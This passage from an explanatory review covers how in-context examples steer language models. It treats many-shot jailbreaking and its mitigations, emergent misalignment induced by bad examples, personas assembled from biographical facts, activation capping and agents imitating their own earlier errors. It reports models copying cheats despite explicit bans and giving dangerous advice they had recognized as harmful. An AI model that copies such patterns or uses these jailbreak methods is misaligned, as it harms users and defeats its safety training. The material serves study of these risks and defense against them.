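The probability reaches 50% when the log odds are zero. If *b + am* is negative, this happens at

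$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{-(b + a m)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### A worked example

Suppose there is no steering, *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. After 16 examples, the evidence is √16 = 4, the log odds are −2, and the probability is about 12%. At 36 examples, the evidence cancels the trained tendency. The table compares this model with one that has a lower *b* and one that has a lower γ.

| Exemplars | *b* = −6, γ = 1 | *b* = −9, γ = 1 | *b* = −6, γ = 0.5 |
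|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 50% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 88% | 27% | 12% |
| 81 | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

In the original model, the first 16 exemplars raise the probability by 12 percentage points, and the next 48 raise it by 76. A tester who stopped at ten exemplars would see little sign of the later increase.

Lowering *b* to −9 makes the behavior about 20 times rarer when there are no exemplars and moves the crossover from 36 to 81. Halving γ instead moves the crossover to 144 but doesn't affect the behavior when there are no exemplars. The two altered models behave identically at 36 exemplars but very differently at 144, so telling them apart requires testing with several different numbers of exemplars.

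The formula can also tentatively describe Vaid's agents. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, which takes the log odds from −2.3 to 1.8. With a single exemplar, $N^{1-\alpha}$ is 1 whatever the discount, so γ would be about 4.1. Two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, and this estimate of γ includes the effects of both the example and the recorded approval. Still, the rise shows that the number of examples needed to overcome a trained tendency can be as low as one.

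### How well it predicts behavior

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with questions that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" fits the trait for half the statements and "no" fits it for the other half, so a model can't show the trait by always giving the same answer.

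Each prompt contained up to 128 example questions answered in character, followed by a new question. The researchers tested every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaging the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random prompts for each combination. For each trait and model, they fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages. They then repeated the fit without a few neighboring steering strengths and predicted the averages at those strengths. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, and at 0.98 and 0.97 for two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

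These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The predictions were for new steering strengths but for numbers of examples already used in the fitting, so they don't test whether a curve fitted to short contexts predicts behavior in long ones. Many of the averages also lie on a plateau near 100%, which any S-shaped curve would match.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test how well results from short contexts predict results from long ones, using small models trained on artificial text. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The average error was about 5% of the mean probability for a Bayesian formula related to the one above, 6% for a simple power law, and 8% or more for two other formulas.

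The formula of Bigelow and colleagues also made accurate predictions outside its main test. It predicted the behavior of Llama-3.1-70B with a correlation of 0.98, though that model adopted the traits after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 for a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Models needed many more examples to overcome the usual meanings of those words than to adopt a persona.

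The formula fits averages better than individual prompts, and an agent has only one context at a time. If each prompt changed a model's behavior abruptly, but at a different number of examples, the average would still rise smoothly. A crossover at 36 examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will behave as trained after reading 20.

The assumption of two separate concepts is also a simplification. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model toward sadness also affected its belief in anger. The formula fails under strong steering, because the answers drift toward chance even after many exemplars. For positive γ, the curve can only rise with *N*, but on ordinary tasks more exemplars sometimes reduce accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 exemplars to 73% with 512.

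### Many-shot jailbreaking

Much of the interest in these curves comes from jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes one that consists almost entirely of examples. The attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a new request. On Claude 2.0, five such conversations had no effect on the tasks tested, while 256 worked consistently. On questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

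The attack became practical when models began to accept longer inputs. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the typical limit at the start of 2023 as about 4,000 tokens. By the spring of 2024, some models could accept a million.

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply, which is lower for likelier replies, follows a power law in the number of exemplars *n*:

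$$-\log P \approx C n^{-\beta} + K$$

When *K* is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *C* sets the height of the line and β its steepness. A larger β means faster learning from the exemplars, whereas a larger α in the earlier formula means that later exemplars add less. The same kind of law described harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. The attack therefore seems to exploit a general ability to learn from examples, and Anil and colleagues warned that it might be hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability.

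Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them to produce a harmful reply. More capable models are therefore not necessarily harder to influence with examples, even if they refuse more reliably without them.

### Moving the starting point and flattening the curve

Training can make a model more resistant to examples in two ways. It can make the behavior less likely to begin with (a lower *b*), or it can make each example count for less (a lower γ). Lowering *b* only raises the number of examples needed to produce the behavior. If γ were zero, no number of examples would have any effect.

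Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, both supervised training on good replies and reinforcement learning that rewards them, raised the line but left its slope about the same. Training aimed at the attack itself had the same result. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten bad exemplars, then tested them with up to 30. Harmful replies became rarer when prompts had few exemplars, but adding exemplars still made them more likely at much the same rate. Because the axes are logarithmic, raising the line by a fixed amount multiplies the number of exemplars an attacker needs by a fixed factor. That may be enough to protect a model that can't read very long prompts.

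Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning lowered the estimated prior for unsafe behaviors, but both versions still adopted them when given enough examples. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior. But in their small artificial models, a training method that contrasts preferred outputs with rejected ones changed the models' knowledge of each task as well as its prior.

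Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened the curve itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, some number puzzles to preserve learning from examples, and long runs of bad exemplars followed by a proper reply. They then tested the model on three sets of harmful requests, two of them from sources not used in training, and on one set of harmless questions to which the exemplars gave insulting answers. The table shows the share of appropriate replies after the longest run of exemplars, averaged over two AI judges. A negative slope means that further exemplars still made bad replies more likely.

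| Test set | Appropriate replies before training | Appropriate replies after training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 55% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Insults | 4% | 99% | +0.001 |

Training hardly changed the model's behavior without exemplars, because the original model already gave appropriate replies to the insult questions about 98% of the time. The original model's rate fell to about 58% with four exemplars and 4% with 48, and training removed nearly all of that decline.

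Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data. Chat software uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's, and a company can strip these markers from anything a user submits. Attackers can respond by inventing their own, so half of the bad examples in training contained invented markers. Prompt length may also contribute to the difference. Anil and colleagues tested their models on prompts three times as long as those used in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths their model had been trained on. Their result therefore doesn't show that the curve stays flat in longer contexts. For the one set where the slope stayed negative, they estimate that failures would return at around 256 examples in the prompt, which would take about four times as much text as they allowed the model to read.

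The training didn't reduce the model's ability to learn a harmless task from examples, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. But in long everyday conversations, the judges usually preferred the original model's replies. These results suggest that γ can vary by type of example within one model, since training can lower it for harmful examples and leave it nearly unchanged for useful ones.

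Developers can also change the context instead of the weights. In one test with 205 bad exemplars, Anil and colleagues put a written warning before and after the prompt, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of proper refusals instead lowered it only to 54%. Explicit warnings can therefore work far better than a few counterexamples, though an explicit ban failed to stop GPT-4.1 in Vaid's experiments.

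### Newer models

The curves described so far come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *History Anchors* (2026) gave newer models an invented record of unsafe actions and a sentence asking them to stay consistent with it. Every aligned frontier model tested went from almost always acting safely to almost always acting unsafely. In two families of models, the stronger ones were more affected, which fits the earlier finding about size. But the experiment combined exemplars with an instruction, so it doesn't give γ for the exemplars alone.

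Some recent models are much more resistant. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments, which could mean that its *b* is very low or that its γ is close to zero. A record with dozens of cheats might still change its behavior if *b* is low, but not if γ is zero. A test with a single example can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Does the model infer a hidden concept?

Bigelow and colleagues argue that examples work by changing a model's belief in a concept, such as the speaker's personality. The good fit of their formula is weak evidence for this, because part of the fit is automatic. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", its probability of "yes" is always the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. Their substantive finding is that this difference grows in a regular way with more examples and steering, but a mechanism that doesn't represent personalities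 could also produce that. Anil and colleagues analyzed simplified induction heads mathematically and found two ways that copying alone can produce similar power laws.

Arora and colleagues also found that other formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one. They compared four formulas on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. Their Bayesian formula doesn't discount later examples, unlike that of Bigelow and colleagues, so the two Bayesian accounts disagree about how evidence adds up. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but say they haven't proved that interpretation.

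How examples generalize is better evidence that models infer concepts. Anil and colleagues found that harmful examples on many topics also affected responses on a topic that none of them covered, whereas examples from a single other topic did not. This is what we would expect if the model infers how broadly an assistant breaks rules, since a narrow set of examples supports only a narrow conclusion. Looser copying could also explain the result, because a varied set is more likely to include something similar to the new request. Even if models do infer a character, they may not accept its beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B could adopt historical personas almost completely without a matching shift in its internal representations of truth.

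Another approach is to test for a property that any Bayesian learner must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, relied on the fact that a learner can't gain information by making up its own data. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin flips, generates 25 more, and then predicts the next one. Averaged over many runs, its prediction should be the same as before it generated any. This was mostly true of the models they tested, though not of GPT-4. When the models generated 100 flips, their predictions drifted more often. Most also clearly failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, at least in these simple settings. The drift is relevant to agents because they constantly read their own output.

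In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models track how much evidence they have. One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but one more flip should change the estimate much more after two flips than after 40. They showed models either a record of 64 flips or a summary of the same results, such as "32 heads and 32 tails". They selected cases where both versions led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new flips. A Bayesian learner would change its estimate equally in both cases, because the two versions contain the same evidence, but only one of six models did. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In the remaining model, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary.

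Li and colleagues also calculated how many new flips the old evidence was worth to each model. The correct number was 64. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the calculated number ranged from 20 to 53 when the old evidence was presented as a record and from 9 to 151 when it was presented as a summary. Larger models were no more accurate. This suggests that the influence of exemplars, too, can depend on how the context presents them as well as on their number.

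The same study shows that steering doesn't always act like a change of prior. A vector applied throughout adds a constant to the log odds, as the formula assumes. But when Li and colleagues added a vector only once and then showed each model 16 new flips, most of the vector's effect disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters. It persisted in a newer model with 27 billion parameters and a different architecture.

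Models came much closer to the Bayesian answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Three open models that first wrote down the counts weighted the 64 flips as if there were 58 to 67, whether they had read the record or the summary. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both versions a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55–73% of the weight it gave the record. Li and colleagues propose that models don't store the amount of evidence behind an answer and have to recover it by rereading the context. If so, software that replaces an agent's history with a summary may change how readily the agent responds to later evidence, even when its current answer stays the same.

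## When narrow examples change behavior on unrelated questions

A model that reads examples of bad financial advice might learn only to give bad financial advice. Or it might infer that the speaker is reckless or malicious, and then answer questions about health or politics as such a person would. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behavior on unrelated questions after exposure to a narrow set of bad examples. They first found it in 2025, in models given further training (fine-tuning) on insecure code. If examples in the context can also cause it, a bad record in an agent's context could affect unrelated tasks.

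### Sixteen examples and 48 questions

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from four families. In the first experiment, each prompt contained 16 questions with harmful answers, all on one topic (medicine, finance or extreme sports). In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the assistant recommends cryptocurrency instead. Each prompt ended with a new question in the same format and a blank response.

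The new questions came from a set of 48 on many subjects, such as how to treat a hangover or whether humans should always control AI. Ordinary imitation could explain a bad answer on the same subject as the examples, so the researchers left out the questions that touched on that subject: seven for medicine, four for finance and two for sports.

GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Two of the researchers also graded 136 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 91% and 93% of these. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o had missed a misaligned reply, so the measured rates are probably a little low.

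A second experiment tested nine of the models with exemplars that were false but harmless. The researchers took these from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, and removed answers that might hurt someone. One exemplar is the claim that London gets much more rain than New York City. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies after 16 exemplars of each kind.

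| Model | Harmful advice | Harmless falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 |

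Without the examples, the judge flagged only one reply across all these models, in which Gemini 3 Pro suggested ways to keep a neighbor off a lawn. The researchers considered that reply unfriendly but legal. The examples therefore caused almost all the misaligned replies. But the same examples had no effect on one model and a large effect on another, so the models' training mattered too.

The harmless falsehoods worked about as well as the harmful advice. Copying cannot easily explain why a false statement about the weather would lead a model to give dangerous advice. The model may have inferred an untrustworthy speaker or a simple general rule, such as "give wrong answers". Afonin and colleagues found that conspiracy theories raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 32.6%, while logical absurdities, such as denying that all positive numbers are positive, raised it only to 3.1%. Conspiracy theories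 also had the larger effect in the other three models tested. The simple rule does not account for this gap, because both kinds of answer are wrong. An inferred speaker may account for it, because a conspiracy theorist is a more familiar character than someone who denies tautologies. Afonin and colleagues call this evidence tentative because the categories have fuzzy boundaries.

### Number of examples, model size and reasoning

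When the exemplars were harmless falsehoods, the misalignment rate rose as their number increased from 2 to 32, more steeply in Gemini 3 Pro than in Kimi K2 Thinking. Even two exemplars could be enough to produce misaligned advice. When its context contained the claims that the color red angers bulls and that people use only a small percentage of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

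Real contexts rarely contain only bad examples. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 1.6% when half of the answers were false and half true, 7.9% when three quarters were false, and 24.2% when all were. True answers therefore offset false ones, as the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts.

Afonin and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible. They compared nine pairs of larger and smaller models, counting a difference only when the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The larger model had the higher rate in five pairs and the lower rate in one, with three ties. In three of the five pairs, however, Qwen3 Max had a rate of about 1% and the smaller model had a rate of exactly zero. The method used to calculate the intervals gives a rate of zero an interval with no width, which makes these differences look more certain than they are. The other two pairs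 compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. The results show that larger size does not protect a model, but they are weak evidence that it increases the risk.

Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models either. Turning it on raised the rate from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash, though the confidence intervals overlapped for both models. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Next come in thinking and non-thinking versions of the same size. The thinking versions had higher rates after harmless falsehoods, but the differences after harmful advice were not significant.

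### Telling the model what to put first

The written reasoning suggests that models often recognize the danger in their misaligned replies before giving them. Afonin and colleagues analyzed 264 reasoning traces, and 67% of those behind misaligned replies mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. One question came from an untrained diver who planned to try out scuba equipment in the ocean. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro weighed completing a pattern of incorrect answers against giving safe advice in its reasoning, then chose the pattern and replied that nothing bad would happen. In another run, it chose safety and listed the ways the diver could die.

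Afonin and colleagues propose that training gives models two aims, to respond safely and to stay consistent with the context, and that bad examples make these aims conflict. If so, telling a model which aim has priority should change how often it misbehaves. They tested this on the prompt containing harmless falsehoods by adding a few words to its start. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies.

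| Model | No instruction | Put safety first | Put context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

(The paper gives the last model's rate without an instruction as 3.4% here and 4.5% elsewhere.)

The safety instruction lowered the rate in all four models, and the context instruction raised it in three. For Gemini 3 Pro, the short safety instruction undid nearly all the effect of 16 exemplars. The exemplars had therefore made the model give the safe answer less often without removing its ability to find it.

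The test is less decisive about the cause. A model that had inferred a reckless character might also drop that character when told to be safe. Telling a model to put its context first is close to telling it to copy, so a higher rate under that instruction may show only that the model follows instructions.

### Behavior to continue or text to consult

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had already tried to produce it in context, but found none when they gave GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code. Afonin and colleagues also found none when they gave 64 such examples to four Gemini and Qwen models. They suspect this was because the examples were code and the questions called for prose. Qwen3 Max, for instance, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a web application.

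Format matters in fine-tuning too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, converted training data between advice and code while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the effect of bad examples depends on how they are presented. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers, word for word, in two formats. In the demonstration format, each answer followed its question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an empty response. In the document format, the answers appeared as excerpts to consult. Demonstrations produced misaligned replies more often than documents did, by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was almost as large on 35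 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

Liu and colleagues then tested which feature of the demonstrations caused the misalignment. A log of the assistant's harmful answers, with no request to continue it, produced misaligned replies 3.9% of the time. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3%. For documents containing harmful advice, the same request raised it from zero to 68.0%, but it had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of matching length. High rates of misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would produce this pattern.

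An agent's context also marks who produced each piece of text. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini followed the pattern about equally in both cases. Grok 4.1's replies were misaligned 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers appeared as its own, but less than 2% of the time when they came from a tool. Agent software that merges tool results and earlier replies into one block of text would remove a distinction that affects how some models behave.

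Several other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. Even in Gemini, the finance examples had their strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and longer contexts led to more refusals. Afonin and colleagues measured their steady rise using harmless falsehoods, which give a model less reason to refuse.

### A character assembled from biographical facts

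Biographical facts can point a model to a particular person, whereas bad advice leaves open which character it infers. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. Each fact, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, was harmless by itself. They then asked for the speaker's name, parents, and place and year of birth, and separately asked open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

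The model's tendency to identify as Hitler rose with the number of facts along an S-shaped curve, which the belief-dynamics formula fitted well. It reached 50% at about six facts and nearly 100% by 15. The average alignment score on five open questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, although the facts contained no moral or political opinions. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74. The model could not have copied these answers from the context, so it must have used the facts to select a character and then drawn on what it had learned about him in pretraining.

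Whether the crossover comes at six facts depends on the persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used the same method and model with 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Thucydides and some invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the identity in 10% of replies after six facts and 50% after 32. It adopted the more famous characters 80–100% of the time and never adopted some of the obscure ones.

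Some datasets had no effect. Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, which earlier researchers had used to change models' characters through fine-tuning. Training on archaic bird names, for instance, had made a model answer like someone living in the 1800s, but putting the same names in context produced essentially no change. They suggest that examples in context must point to a coherent character that pretraining covered well. But fine-tuning on these data did bring out a character, so the examples may also have been too weak as evidence when the model only read them.

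The model may detect that it is playing a part. When one reader repeated the experiment with all the facts in a single user message, Llama's response included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that adopting a persona from context is "largely role-play".

Measurements of the models' hidden states fit this description. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers (2026)* examined Llama-3.1-8B as it read more and more statements by a psychopathic speaker. In the layer that best separated the personas, the weight of that persona in the hidden state rose from 0.33 to 0.95. So the model seems to represent the character it is imitating.

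Fine-tuning for emergent misalignment can go further and change what a model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that this fine-tuning shifted Llama 3.3 70B's representation of false claims denying or endorsing historical atrocities 28% of the way toward its representation of true statements. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Fine-tuning the same model to play historical figures shifted its representation of the figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time.

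Misalignment from context and from training also spreads differently across questions. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's hidden states to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, more distant questions drew less harmful replies, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. When the original models instead read eight demonstrations of evil answers, the average correlation was +0.43 and varied widely between models. Those demonstrations were openly evil answers to general questions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about narrow bad advice. Still, it suggests that similar behavior from examples and from training may have different internal causes.

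### The Assistant Axis

If a model's context can change its character, it would help to measure how far the model has moved from its usual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the hidden states that does this. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts per role. They averaged the hidden states over the responses in each role and did the same for the models' default character. The axis is the difference between the default average and the mean of the role averages:

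$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here *R* is the number of roles the model fully adopted. A response's position on the axis is the projection of its hidden state onto *v*. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the Assistant end, while the ghost and bard roles lie near the other end.

Pushing the hidden states away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to adopt other identities, while pushing them toward it made jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona less successful. The axis also affects models that have only been pretrained, where it favors helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant largely from characters learned in pretraining, as Marks and colleagues proposed. The axis may not be the only direction that separates the Assistant from other characters,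 and *Many Are My Names (2026)* uses a similar direction only for measurement.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict each response's position from the user's latest message, which explained 53–77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous response. They infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position.

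The two figures are compatible. Suppose the latest message completely determines the model's position, and positions on successive turns have a correlation of *r*. The change in position then also depends on the previous message, so the latest message explains only about (1 − *r*)/2 of the variance in that change, or 10% if *r* is 0.8. If each message had instead moved the model a further step from its previous position, the messages should have predicted the change much better.

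However, the regression doesn't rule out a lasting influence from earlier turns, because a user's latest message often reveals the subject of the whole conversation and responds to what the model has just written. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an innocent question, followed by a harmful request. The farther its first response was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied with the request.

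Agents also work for much longer than 15 turns. *ContextEcho (2026)* tested 23 models from ten organizations on long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their usual character, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Compressing the history didn't reliably undo the drift, but inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens brought back the usual assistant tone in all of them.

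The axis also offers a way to stabilize a model without changing its context or its weights. In activation capping, software checks the position *⟨h, v⟩* as the model runs, with *v* scaled to length one, and raises it to a minimum τ whenever it falls below:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Capping with τ set near the Assistant's typical position reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method only limits how far any context can move the model along this one direction, so it would not stop a model from copying bad behavior while staying in its usual character.

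### Tendencies that appear only in familiar contexts

A context can also bring out bad behavior without containing an example of it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even with that instruction.

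The prompt and the training were both necessary for this. The request contained no examples of harmful behavior, but it resembled the coding tasks used in training, and that resemblance was enough to bring out a tendency the usual test had missed. A trained disposition can therefore consist of different tendencies in different contexts, and testing it in one neutral context may reveal only the mildest.

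The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry. The highest rate for any one question was 8.7%.

These findings complicate a result that Marks and colleagues used to support their account of character. Training on insecure code had seemed harmless when the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as preparation for a class, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

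Attempts to remove such tendencies can leave them in place but harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, but they were still about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt included the formatting request. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explains the bad behavior, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. They used this method while training GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler. When tested without the instruction, most of the models almost never identified as him. When the instruction was in the prompt, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona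 back. Training on a model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced these effects but did not reliably eliminate them.

Context alone can set up a similar condition. Berczi and colleagues mixed biographical facts about Hitler, marked with formatting tags, with an equal number of untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and more like an assistant when it didn't, and swapping the tags reversed this pattern.

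The same researchers also tested whether examples could undo a persona that training had created. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then gave it examples of normal assistant answers. The examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment in a model fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14% in one fine-tuned for five. In the less heavily trained versions, the first four to eight examples made the persona more common. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format triggered the trained persona before the content of the answers had much effect.

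An example can therefore influence an agent both through the behavior it shows and through its resemblance to training data. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the example with a harmless one in the same format. If the bad behavior continues, imitation of the original example cannot fully explain it.

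## How an agent imitates its own earlier steps

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the examples. On a long task, the agent writes most of them itself, because its earlier steps stay in its context. These steps come from the same task and have the same format as the next step, and they include any mistakes the agent has made.

This affects how errors add up. Suppose first that an agent gets each step right with a constant probability *p*. Its chance of completing *H* steps without an error is $p^H$, so the number of steps at which this chance falls to *s* is

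$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a constant accuracy of 99% per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If each bad step in the context instead tripled the odds of another (a figure invented for illustration), an agent with an initial error rate of 2% would make its first mistake after 50 steps on average, its second after another 17, its third after 6 more and its fourth after 3 more. This calculation ignores the agent's good steps, which would make errors less likely. But if bad steps do make further ones more likely, an early mistake does much more harm than it would at a constant error rate.

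### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

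The accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake wasn't counted again. The decline could therefore mean either that the models handle long contexts badly or that their own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length explained part of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

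Copying an earlier number can't fully explain the effect, because each turn calls for a new total. The model seems to infer something more general. This could be that the speaker is bad at sums, which is close to what the researchers suggest, or that the total in this conversation doesn't have to change by the number in the dictionary. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

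Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Self-conditioning persisted, however, and their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Reasoning before answering solved the problem on this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks rather than continue texts, or that the models may depend less on their history because the software removes their earlier reasoning from it. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In Afonin and colleagues' experiments, however, reasoning gave no protection, and the models often noticed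 the pattern in their context and decided to follow it.

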